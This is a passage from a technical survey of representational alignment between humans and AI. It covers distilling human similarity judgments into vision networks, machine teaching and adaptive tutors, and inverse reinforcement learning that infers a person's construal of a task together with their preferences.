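Finally, they adjusted the weights of other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. The penalty for a mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a triplet and the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.18 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if they matched exactly. A second penalty keeps the student's weights close to their starting values, to preserve the fine distinctions that naive fitting destroyed.

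The student models had been trained on class labels, captions, or images alone, and retraining moved all of their representations towards the human layout. In one label-trained network, lizards had been represented near plants and fruits of similar colour and texture. After retraining, they were near other animals.

### Agreement with people

To test more than the broad distinctions in THINGS, the researchers collected a new dataset, Levels, from 473 people. Some triplets show pictures from three different categories, some show three pictures from one category, and some show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet.

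The largest gains came on triplets with three different kinds of thing. The student models agreed with the majority answer on 35% to 57% of these before retraining and on 66% to 69% afterwards. A single person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The models can exceed that figure because a majority answer is less erratic than one person's, so their higher scores don't mean that they understand human similarity judgments better than people do.

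On triplets within a single category, the students' accuracy ranged from 41% to 63% before retraining and from 59% to 63% afterward. DINOv1, the most accurate student at the start, did not improve. On triplets that cross a category boundary, every student ended at 93% or 94%, though several had started close to that.

The student models' uncertainty also became more human-like. For triplets containing three different kinds of thing, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

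### Few-shot learning and robustness

With one labelled example per class, retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. In the best case, DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on a dataset of pet breeds. Larger networks gained more. With ten examples per class, accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points for a small label-trained network, 6.3 for a medium one and 8.3 for a large one.

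Retraining also improved every student on all four BREEDS tests, which include Entity-13 and check whether a classifier trained on Dalmatians, for example, still recognises a poodle as a dog. On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, the gains averaged 5.6 points and reached 9.5. The average gain over several variants of ImageNet was only 2.6 points, and the SigLIP models became slightly worse on corrupted images and artistic renditions. SigLIP2, a stronger successor, gained little or nothing on these variants and sometimes lost accuracy.

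### Human judgments or a stronger teacher?

A student in this experiment receives more training, guidance from a powerful teacher network, and human similarity structure all at once. To separate the effect of the human similarity structure, a longer preprint of the study by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) includes a control that repeats the procedure with the same teacher but without fitting the teacher to human answers. The table gives the percentage of Levels triplets on which each of three students matched the majority answer.

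| Student and triplet type | Original | Teacher without human data | Teacher fitted to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (class labels), different kinds | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| SigLIP (captions), different kinds | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2 (images alone), different kinds | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| ViT-B, same category | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| SigLIP, same category | 53.4 | 57.4 | 60.9 |
| DINOv2, same category | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 |

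For ViT-B, initially the weakest of the three, the ordinary teacher alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the gain in comparing different kinds of thing and over three-quarters of the gain within categories. For SigLIP, most of the gain in comparing different kinds of thing came from the human data. DINOv2 got worse with the ordinary teacher and improved only with the one fitted to human data.

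In a further check, 49 people rated 200 pairs of pictures on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the version that had the human-fitted teacher and at −0.12 with the other. But the raters had been instructed to ignore superficial visual features, which favours a model that groups pictures by content.

Fitting the teacher to human similarity judgments seems to make these networks learn somewhat faster, but it accounts for a small part of AligNet's improvement in few-shot learning. In one-shot accuracy, the AligNet version differed much less from the version trained with an unfitted teacher than from the original network. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that the few-shot gains come largely from the teacher and the method of transferring its knowledge. Fitting the teacher to people still helped in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset,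 and the advantage was statistically significant.

The choice of triplets also affects one-shot accuracy, which was consistently and substantially lower with random triplets than with triplets built from clusters. Triplets built from ImageNet's class labels did just as well as those built from clusters.

AligNet training also cannot replace ordinary training. A network that started from random weights and learned only from the artificial judgments reached about 27% one-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size that had learned from captions first. On Entity-13, which tests broad categories, the network trained from scratch matched the pretrained students. This suggests that AligNet mainly teaches broad categories.

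It is harder to say how much the human data adds to robustness, because the results on BREEDS and the ImageNet variants compare each retrained network with its original version, not with the control. The human data may help, since the teacher itself improved on BREEDS when the researchers retrained it on its own human-fitted labels, and that gain could hardly have come from a stronger teacher.

The 2023 study had a different control, in which the researchers fitted the map to answers that people had not given. The map then either changed nothing or made the network considerably worse. The content of the answers clearly matters, but the result doesn't prove that they must come from human judges. A sharper test would fit the teacher to another sensible set of broad categories, such as those in a dictionary, and compare the results.

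### Similarity of meaning and similarity of appearance

THINGS mostly captures similarity of meaning. Other researchers have fine-tuned networks on judgments of how alike two images look, and the benefits appear in tasks other than naming new categories, which AligNet was tested on. Sundaram and colleagues (2024) tested networks aligned in the same way as DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on such judgments. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that these networks did better than unaligned ones at counting objects, retrieving particular items and dividing an image into its parts.

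Aligning a network with one kind of human judgment can weaken its agreement with another. After AligNet retraining, DINOv1 became slightly but significantly worse at predicting which of two distorted image patches people would find closer to the original. Most of the other retrained models improved, and all the changes were small.

More training does not by itself produce this second kind of alignment. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared image transformers with human judgments of distorted pictures and found that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation all reduced the match, even though they usually raise classification accuracy. Whether alignment helps may therefore depend on which judgments a developer chooses to match. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured the two kinds separately and found that agreement with people on broad similarities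 correlated strongly with a vision model's interpretability.

### Eight categories in place of millions of judgments

If the human answers mainly supply a broad layout, there may be easier ways to get it. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Yash Mehta and Michael Bonner trained hundreds of networks from scratch to sort ImageNet pictures into between 2 and 64 classes, instead of the usual 1,000.

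The researchers made most of the labels automatically. They took an existing network's encodings of all the pictures, found the direction along which the encodings varied most, and split the pictures into two classes at the median. Splitting again along a second direction gave four classes, and a third gave eight. A label from eight classes carries at most three bits of information per picture, compared with about ten for a label from 1,000.

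Mehta and Bonner used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to measure alignment with human similarity judgments from THINGS. They chose each network's best layer using 370 objects and scored it on the other 1,484. Networks trained on eight classes derived from CLIP matched people better than the same design trained on 1,000 classes, and better than every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP. Networks trained on coarse labels with only 10,000 pictures, about 1% of the total, still beat a 1,000-class network trained on all of them. In brain recordings from people and macaques, eight classes were enough to match or exceed 1,000-class training in the higher visual areas.

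The categories have to be meaningful. Networks trained on labels based on raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, aligned with the brain recordings less well than an untrained network did. Labels built by hand from three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) worked nearly as well as those from CLIP.

So a network can acquire a human-like layout without being trained on similarity judgments. People still contributed knowledge by writing the captions that CLIP learned from and choosing the three distinctions behind the handmade labels. Even such indirect human input may be unnecessary for some low-level aspects of vision. In *From Images to Perception* (2025), a biologically inspired network that learned only to reconstruct images developed representations that correlated strongly with people's judgments of image quality.

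Mehta and Bonner's results concern alignment and don't establish that coarse training helps a network learn new categories faster. The naive map of 2023 is a reason for caution, because it also produced strong agreement on broad categories but lost finer distinctions, such as that between an otter and a warthog. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising fine categories needs further learning, and they propose teaching a network the broad divisions before the finer ones.

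## Machine teachers and human students

In the studies covered so far, people supplied labels or judgments and machines learned from them. An AI tutor reverses these roles. It may know a subject better than any human teacher and still organise it so differently from a student that its examples mislead. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching*, asked whether a student learns more from an expert who sees the material differently or from a less expert teacher who sees it as the student does. In the published version, *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (2025), they named their experimental setting GRADE.

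### One example per class

In GRADE, items sit in the cells of a square grid, and an item's position is its representation, so neighbouring items are alike. The items' classes form either columns or quadrants. The researchers may swap cells so that the teacher sees the same items in a different arrangement. They measure alignment by correlating the distances between items in the two grids.

The teacher finds the centre of each class in its own grid and reveals one item there with its label. The student then gives every other item the label of the nearest revealed item in its own grid. The student takes the teacher's labelled examples at face value, whereas Alice in the triplet game sent comparisons. The researchers vary the teacher's knowledge separately, by giving it a set probability of believing the wrong label for any item.

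In a made-up example, nine items fall into three classes: A (items 1, 4 and 7), B (2, 5 and 8) and C (3, 6 and 9). One teacher knows every label but sees the items in a different arrangement from the student's. Another sees the same arrangement as the student but has two labels wrong.

| Row | Student and error-prone teacher | Accurate teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 2 3 | 1 5 3 |
| Middle | 4 5 6 | 7 2 9 |
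| Bottom | 7 8 9 | 4 8 6 |

The alignment between the two grids is 0.37. In the accurate teacher's grid, items 7, 2 and 9 lie at the centres of their classes, so the teacher reveals those three with their correct labels. In the student's grid, item 1 is next to item 2 and two steps from item 7, so the student labels it B, although it is an A. The student gets item 3 wrong for the same reason. Item 8 is equally close to items 7 and 9 but is in a different class from both, so the student gets it wrong too. The student labels three of the six remaining items correctly, while guessing would get two on average.

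The error-prone teacher wrongly classifies item 1 as C and item 3 as A. These mistakes shift its centres for A and C slightly, but items 4 and 6 are still the class members closest to those centres, and item 5 is still the centre of B. The teacher reveals these three items with the correct labels, and the student labels the other six correctly, including the two that the teacher misclassified.

A teacher's errors do the most damage when they affect the examples it shows. If this teacher had confused items 4 and 5 instead, it would have shown both with the wrong labels, and the student would have got only two of six right.

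### Simulations and a study with 480 people

The simulations repeated this on larger grids with many combinations of error and alignment. For teachers with the same error rate, better alignment helped the student, as long as the teacher was not wrong too often. Some error-prone teachers with well-aligned grids produced better students than accurate teachers with poorly aligned grids. The pattern held across grid sizes and numbers of classes.

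These results don't test the U-shaped curve of the triplet theory. Shuffling a grid pushes its alignment towards zero but hardly below it, so the simulations contain almost no strongly reversed teachers. The simulated student also has no way to discover that a message needs reversing.

Sucholutsky and colleagues then recruited 480 people online as students. Half saw a 6 × 6 grid of blank cells, where position was the only clue. The others saw a 7 × 7 grid of stick-figure dinosaurs that varied in nine features, such as neck length, with similar dinosaurs placed near one another. The classes formed either quadrants or columns, and the teachers had one of six levels of alignment, which made 24 conditions with 20 people in each.

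People generally did better with better-aligned teachers. An increase of 0.1 in alignment went with 2.1 percentage points more accuracy on the blank grid and 1.4 points more with the dinosaurs. The trend with the dinosaurs was statistically significant (p = 0.037), while the trend on the blank grid narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.054).

The ordering of the best-aligned teachers was less clear when the classes formed columns. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest this is because people don't expect classes to be arranged that way. Several participants filled in the grid with tile-like patterns instead of copying the nearest label. The correlations between alignment and accuracy fit this explanation on the blank grid, where they were 0.91 for quadrants and 0.59 for columns, but not with the dinosaurs, where they were 0.52 and 0.86. Each correlation is based on six teachers, so differences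 this large could easily be due to chance.

### How much error can alignment offset?

Sucholutsky and colleagues report that a teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 produced similar outcomes to one with an error rate of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.8. If this held widely, a developer could accept a much higher error rate in a tutor that organises material as its students do.

Every teacher in the human study labelled its examples correctly, because testing all the combinations would have cost too much. The researchers added errors afterwards by flipping a share of the true labels at random and marking people's answers again with the altered key. So nobody in the study learned from a mistaken teacher, which might have chosen worse examples or shown labels that formed no sensible pattern.

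The average trends also make the comparison hard to generalise. Raising alignment from 0.3 to 0.8 adds about 10 points on the blank grid. If a student scores 60% on four classes with the better-aligned teacher, flipping 40% of the labels in the key would cut that score to about 41%, while a student of the accurate but poorly aligned teacher would score about 50%. The reported equivalence therefore probably comes from conditions where alignment mattered more than average or where students scored poorly throughout, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that alignment helps.

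Another difficulty is that the study didn't collect participants' own similarity judgments. It treated the grid on the screen as each person's representation, so someone who thought neck length mattered far more than body length counted as having the same representation as everyone else.

### One teacher, many students

A teacher can do better by choosing examples to suit the student's grid instead of its own. Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated such "student-centric" teachers. Each one had a correct model of every student in its class, tried 100 random sets of examples, worked out how the students would answer, and kept the set with the best average result.

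Even this teacher struggles with a varied class. Suppose a second student joins the nine-item lesson and sees the items as the accurate teacher does. Items 4, 5 and 6 teach the first student perfectly, and items 7, 2 and 9 teach the second perfectly, but no set of three examples works perfectly for both. In the simulations, average performance fell as classes grew. When students came in clusters of 50 with similar grids, an error-free student-centric teacher could teach one whole cluster before results suffered, and teachers with more errors could teach fewer students. Students whose grids were unlike everyone else's gained up to 10 percentage points from a student-centric teacher.

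Letting students ask questions is another way to handle differences between them. Balzan, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation*, simulated three groups of 30 students who could each see only some features of a concept. When the teacher stopped too early, students' questions filled the remaining gaps. A teacher that kept going also taught every student, but once the teacher had enough experience of the groups, adapting to them and taking questions took fewer steps on average.

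For a school with several teachers, the matching procedure in GRADE uses the simulated relationship between error, alignment and accuracy to predict how each student would do with each teacher, then assigns the student to the teacher with the highest prediction. The table gives results for pools of 1,000 simulated students and 30 teachers on the 6 × 6 grid, where guessing would score about 17%. The pass mark is 45%.

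| Assignment | Average accuracy | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth | Students passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 17% | 52% | 9% |
| Everyone to the most accurate teacher | 39% | 25% | 57% | 20% |
| Matching procedure | 39% | 24% | 61% | 23% |
| Best possible | 49% | 36% | 71% | 54% |

Matching students to teachers clearly beat random assignment, but on average it did no better than sending everyone to the most accurate teacher. The students who benefited were those already doing best. When the students came in clusters, matching led by about one point.

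The best possible assignment scored ten points higher, so the choice of teacher matters a lot. The error rate and overall alignment score for each pairing evidently leave out much of what makes a set of examples suit a student. As in the nine-item lesson, the result depends on which few items the teacher reveals. A real school would also have to measure the error rates and alignment scores, which the simulation supplied.

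### When the student's representation changes

GRADE covers a single lesson in which the student's grid stays fixed, but people's representations change as they learn. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity* (2026), people rated the similarity of pictures of skin lesions before and after learning to diagnose them. Afterwards, they rated pairs of haemangiomas 2.21 points more alike and pairs of basal cell carcinomas slightly less alike. A tutor matched to its students' initial ratings would soon be using an outdated model of how they see the pictures.

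Some of this change may be the purpose of teaching. *Neural alignment predicts learning outcomes in students* (2021) followed students through an introductory computer science course with repeated brain scans. Those whose brain activity patterns were closer to experts' did better in the final exam, and each student did better on the concepts where their patterns matched more closely. The study is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the match caused the learning, but it suggests that a tutor should start from a student's way of organising the material and move it towards an expert's, much as researchers have tried to teach chess experts concepts taken from a machine.

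### Tutors that model the learner

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, tested a machine teacher that resembles people in general. They used image networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to their input, which makes them respond to pictures more like people do. A network's score for the correct class predicted how often people would recognise a picture. When the researchers adjusted the pixels to raise that score, people found the picture easier to recognise.

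They used both abilities to train beginners to classify moths, skin lesions and colon tissue. Learners started with easy, enhanced pictures and moved on to harder, unaltered ones, while a control group saw random pictures. The group taught this way scored 60% on new, unaltered pictures of four moth species, and the control group scored 47%. The scores for four kinds of skin lesion were 47% and 38%. Training this way also took 20% to 23% less time.

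These are large gains for people who saw only 128 training pictures, but alignment may not explain all of them. Showing the easier pictures in shuffled order, without any enhancement, raised accuracy by about as much as the full method. No comparison group was taught by a less human-like network. The method also follows the same schedule for everyone, so it can't adapt to individual learners.

A tutor that adapts has to infer what a student is thinking from what the student does. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) tested this ability in a puzzle. A simulated learner crosses a network of points that carry rewards, but knows only some of the links between them. The teacher sees the learner's route and may reveal one link. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) define the value of revealing link x as

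U(x) = Σ P(T | route) × [V(T + x) − V(T)].

Here T is one possible set of links that the learner knows, P is the probability of T given the route, and V is the highest reward the learner can plan for with those links. The teacher calculates how much the new link would help for each set of links the learner might know.

For most of the language models, this formula fitted the choice of links better than simple rules did, such as pointing to the largest rewards. Human teachers had taught better after first listing three links that the learner might not know, but the same exercise didn't reliably improve the models' teaching and sometimes made it worse. The learner in this task is missing facts, which are easier for a teacher to infer than a different way of organising facts that both know.

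Other methods model a student's concepts more directly. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) introduced ATOM, which infers a student's prior beliefs and selects examples to correct them. Dartmouth's *New Technique Maps What Students Know Using Short Quizzes* (2026) describes a mathematical version of the "mental map" that a teacher uses to relate a new idea to what a student already knows. Such a map could help a tutor choose its explanations, but it would take a teaching trial to show that students learn more as a result.

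In the largest test of an adaptive tutor covered here, the tutor tracked students' mastery rather than their concepts. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 770 students from a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same lessons and chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them either to a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard, or to a sequence that adapted to each student.

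The adaptive system described each student with three numbers: initial performance, the highest level the student could reach, and learning speed. A language model read the student's code and chats to judge how many serious attempts a problem had taken and whether the student was trying to understand or just asking for answers. The system kept many candidate descriptions of the student and updated their probabilities using this evidence. It then simulated sequences of problems, chose the one with the best predicted result, and gave the student the first problem from that sequence.

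Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken in person without AI, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues' analysis suggests that the gain came from greater engagement. The trial is good evidence for adjusting difficulty to the individual, but it leaves open the question that GRADE raised. Two students with the same three numbers may misunderstand a Python loop in different ways, and this system would not take that difference into account when choosing their next problem.

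## Inferring a person's goals when they see the situation differently

A machine that helps people with everyday tasks has to work out what they want, and it will misjudge that if it is wrong about what they understand. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone waiting to cross a busy street who is standing in a bike lane without knowing it is there. An observer who assumes that everybody sees the lane might conclude that this person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

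People rarely make that mistake, because they infer what someone knows and what they want together. Suppose Alice walks past a Korean food truck and a Lebanese one to reach a Mexican one. An onlooker concludes that she knows the Mexican truck is there and that she prefers it. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses this example to explain inverse planning, or reasoning backwards from actions to the mental states that would produce them.

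### From actions to wishes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine-learning version: it infers what someone wants from what they do. It describes wants as a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and assumes that people act to collect as much reward as they can, apart from random slips. If ζ is the observed series of steps, Bayes' rule gives

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ).

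P(R) is how plausible the wants R were before the person's steps ζ were observed. P(ζ | R) is how likely someone with those wants would be to take these steps, and P(ζ) scales the results so they add up to 1. Inferring wants has an advantage over copying people because wants carry over to new places. A machine that has learned at home that someone dislikes spinach can predict what they will avoid in a restaurant.

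To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer needs to know what each action leads to. Standard IRL uses the true rules of the task, T, and assumes that the person plans with them too. Rane and colleagues replace T with the person's construal, T̃, the simplified picture of a task that a person actually plans with. The observer then infers the reward and the construal together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ).

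The observer can now compare two explanations for the person in the bike lane: they see the lane and want a collision, or they haven't noticed the lane and want to cross. Both explain the behaviour, but the second is far more plausible even before the observer sees what the person does.

### Alice and the bakery

In the main example from Rane and colleagues, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't know that any of the buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant.

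The researchers turned this story into grid mazes. Square blocks stand for buildings, and some blocks contain "notches", paler squares that a walker can pass through. Simulated walkers preferred either the bakery or the fast-food restaurant, and either used the notches or treated every block as solid. Each of these four kinds of walker crossed three mazes. The walker who preferred the bakery but ignored the notches could reach it in only one maze and went to the fast-food restaurant in the other two.

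This made-up calculation applies the two methods to these trips. Suppose that on each trip Alice has a 0.9 probability of going to the place she would choose given what she knows, and a 0.1 probability of going to the other place. All four combinations of preference and knowledge are equally likely beforehand, and her destinations are the only evidence.

| Alice prefers | Knows about the passages | Expected destinations | Probability of the actual trips |
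|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | Bakery, bakery, bakery | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | Bakery, fast food, fast food | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
| Fast food | Yes | Fast food, fast food, fast food | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | Fast food, fast food, fast food | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |

The reward-only method assumes that Alice knows about the passages, so it uses only the rows marked "yes" and gives a 90% probability that she prefers fast food. The joint method uses all four rows and gives an 82% probability that she prefers the bakery.

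The simulations gave the same result. For this walker, the reward-only model assigned high probability to the wrong preference, while the joint model correctly inferred a preference for the bakery. The two models did about equally well on the walkers who understood notches.

In the made-up calculation, the joint method gets the right answer only because of the trip on which the bakery was openly accessible. Without that trip, it would give fast food a probability of about 66%, which is still less misleading than the reward-only method's 99%. Allowing for Alice's ignorance can reveal what she wants only if some of her behaviour reflects her preference.

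### A bound that says too little

Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to worry about construals. They borrow a theorem from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, who studied learners whose demonstrator faces different rules, such as a self-driving car that learns from someone driving a car with different handling. The theorem limits how much performance the learner can lose through the mismatch:

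gap ≤ γR_max / (1 − γ)² × D.

Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward with each step of delay, and R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. D, which measures the mismatch, is found by adding up the absolute differences between the two sets of outcome probabilities for each action in each place and taking the largest total.

With a discount of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. Suppose Alice mistakes a passage for a wall. She thinks that walking into it would certainly leave her where she is, when it would certainly take her through. Both probabilities are off by 1, so D is 2 and the bound is 180. But total reward in this setting can only range from −10 to 10, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. No gap can exceed 20, so a bound of 180 is uninformative in the case it is meant to illustrate.

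The bound is useful only when D is below about 0.22. If a door always opens but someone believes it opens 95% of the time, D is 0.1 and the bound is 9. Because D depends on the single worst error, one overlooked passage in a corner that nobody visits would make the bound useless.

Both papers call the bound tight, but in Viano and colleagues' worked example the gap is γ/(1 − γ) × D, which would be 18 here, or a tenth of the bound. That is still close to the maximum of 20, so a mismatch can cause a large loss. However, an upper limit cannot show that a loss actually occurs. The evidence that misreading a construal leads to misreading a preference comes from the maze simulation.

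### One hundred people watch the walkers

Rane and colleagues showed 100 people replays of the same routes. For each walker, participants answered two true-or-false questions about whether the walker realised that notches were passable and whether the walker preferred the pink goal, which stood for the bakery.

In the hard scenario, where the walker preferred the bakery but ignored the notches, 70% of people inferred the preference correctly and 30% made the same error as the reward-only model. In the other three scenarios, 98% or 99% inferred it correctly.

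People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and at 0.757 with the reward-only model's. Each correlation is based on only four scenarios, which is too few to distinguish the two models. The usual 95% interval around 0.757 runs from about −0.75 to 0.99, which includes 0.970. The hard scenario is better evidence for the joint model, because the two models gave opposite answers there and most people gave the same answer as the joint model.

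Participants also read in the instructions that notches can be hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that a goal could then seem inaccessible. The instructions added that people always pick their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The study therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's construal when prompted, but not that they would do so unprompted.

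### Why behaviour alone is not enough

That last instruction gave participants an assumption they couldn't have learned by watching. The joint model also has assumptions built into it, namely that Alice has one of two construals and that she plans sensibly with it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

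They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Even a complete record of what Alice would do in every situation would fit all of these descriptions:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever she wants.
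- She wants to take exactly the steps she takes, each for its own sake.
- She wants to avoid every one of those steps, and always picks the action she likes least.

Every sensible account of Alice also has a mirror image, in which all her wants are reversed and she plans as badly as possible.

Scientists usually deal with such oddities by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that the absurd accounts are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. The mirror image is about as simple as the original. They argue, less formally, that a sensible account is longer because it has to include each human bias. For instance, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

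Their poker example shows how this can happen without any absurdity. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as though his is stronger. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably can't beat her. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite goals, depending on how she judges the cards.

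People infer what others want all day and often agree with one another, so the theorem doesn't show that such inference is hopeless. They must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The theorem does mean that the answer from joint inference is only as good as its list of construals and its theory of planning. If either is wrong, watching the person for longer may not help.

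Even the right theory of planning may not be enough to infer a person's goals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers agents whose patience changes with the length of the wait, as people's seems to. Such a person might prefer £50 today to £55 tomorrow, but £55 in 31 days to £50 in 30. For these agents, IRL generally cannot learn enough about the reward to identify the best way to satisfy it.

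How much this matters depends on the machine's purpose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a machine that only has to imitate a person can use a wrong account of their motives if it helps with the imitation, but a machine that has to understand what the person wants needs a correct one.

### Known goals and direct questions

One remedy is to watch people act when their goal is already known. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) start with tasks whose rewards are given, use people's actions to estimate how they think the world works, and then use that estimate to infer their goals in new tasks. For example, we could ask Alice to walk to an address behind an unlocked building. If she takes the long way round, she probably doesn't know about the passage.

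Reddy and colleagues' method needs several known tasks with different goals to infer what a person believes. With only one task, it could explain any action by assuming that the person expected the action to lead straight to the goal. The method can in principle work without known rewards, but the researchers found that people's beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn.

In simulation, their method let standard IRL recover the right rewards from misguided demonstrations. They also tested it on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The system estimated how each player thought the controls worked, inferred where they were trying to go, and chose the action that would actually take them there. The estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

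Asking someone about their goals can be quicker than inferring them from demonstrations. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that it is much easier for someone to say they want coffee at eight every morning than to demonstrate it by making coffee at eight for several days.

But asking Alice what she knew may not reveal what she prefers. Suppose an observer has seen only her two trips to the fast-food restaurant when the bakery was in the courtyard, and asks whether she knew about the passages. She says no. In the made-up calculation, her answer cancels the misleading evidence from those trips and brings the odds between bakery and fast food back to even, because someone who thinks only one place is open will go there whichever she prefers. To learn her preference, the observer still has to ask where she would rather go, or tell her about the passages and see what she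 does next.

### Drivers who overlook ice

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) tests whether standard IRL can account for a person's failure to notice something by attributing an unusual preference to them. In the test, a simulated driver who tends to ignore ice has to reach a goal without hitting traffic cones or parked cars, and the car may slip sideways on an icy patch.

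They gave IRL the driver's true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjustments for randomness and impatience. IRL still couldn't reproduce the driver's behaviour. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the best imitation crossed one and largely avoided the other. The imitation also drove more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. In this case, a driver who overlooks ice behaves differently from one who likes it, so the behaviour can distinguish the right model of attention from one that wrongly assumes a preference for ice.

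Banerjee and colleagues then tried to infer what drivers overlook by observing how they drive. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, they estimated biases about ice and cones well, but biases about parked cars less accurately. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that the bias barely changes how they drive. The method also worked in ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, where 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough.

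These tests are close to a best case, because the rewards were known and the simulated drivers followed the same theory of attention that the method used to interpret them. The researchers have not yet tested the method on human driving, or used it to infer rewards and attention together as Rane and colleagues did.

Both studies build on value-guided construal, a theory of attention that Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022 and that is now being challenged. According to the theory, people simplify a situation in the way that best balances making a good plan against having few things to keep in mind. A driver overtaking on a motorway should notice the car ahead and a car in the passing lane, but not one parked at the roadside, because the parked car doesn't affect the plan.

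Finding the best simplification seems to require working through the full problem first, which would defeat the purpose. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people start with almost nothing in mind, imagine a route step by step, and add an obstacle only when the imagined route is about to run into it.

They compared the two theories on data from Ho and colleagues' own maze experiments. In two of these experiments, obstacles stayed hidden until a participant moved the mouse over them. The just-in-time model's predictions of which obstacles people would uncover correlated with the results at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. In an experiment that tested memory for obstacles, the two models' correlations were nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.93.

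If the just-in-time account is right, what people notice depends on which route they think of first, so they can miss something well worth knowing. Alice could overlook a passage to her favourite bakery because she imagined another route first. A machine that assumed she had chosen the best simplification might take this as a sign that she didn't much care about the bakery.

### Robots and what matters for a task

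In robotics, by contrast, the person often cares about something that the robot's representation leaves out. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot carrying a mug of coffee. The user may care about the angle of the mug and its distance from a laptop. If the robot represents only the length of the path, no amount of feedback will teach it the right behaviour. Representing too much is also a problem, because the robot may rely on details that happened to accompany good behaviour in training.

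Bobu and colleagues combine both concerns in one score:

alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ dim(Φ_R).

Here φ_R and φ_H are the robot's and the person's representations of the same situation. F is the linear map that best recovers the person's representation from the robot's, and the sum adds up the remaining errors over all situations. The last term subtracts a penalty, weighted by λ, for each dimension the robot uses. The first part resembles linear predictivity, which by itself would reward a robot for storing everything, and the penalty discourages that.

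Applying this score to Alice uncritically would be a mistake. A robot fetching her coffee should use her construal to interpret her past trips, but it should plan its own route with its fuller map, since she would presumably welcome the shortcut.

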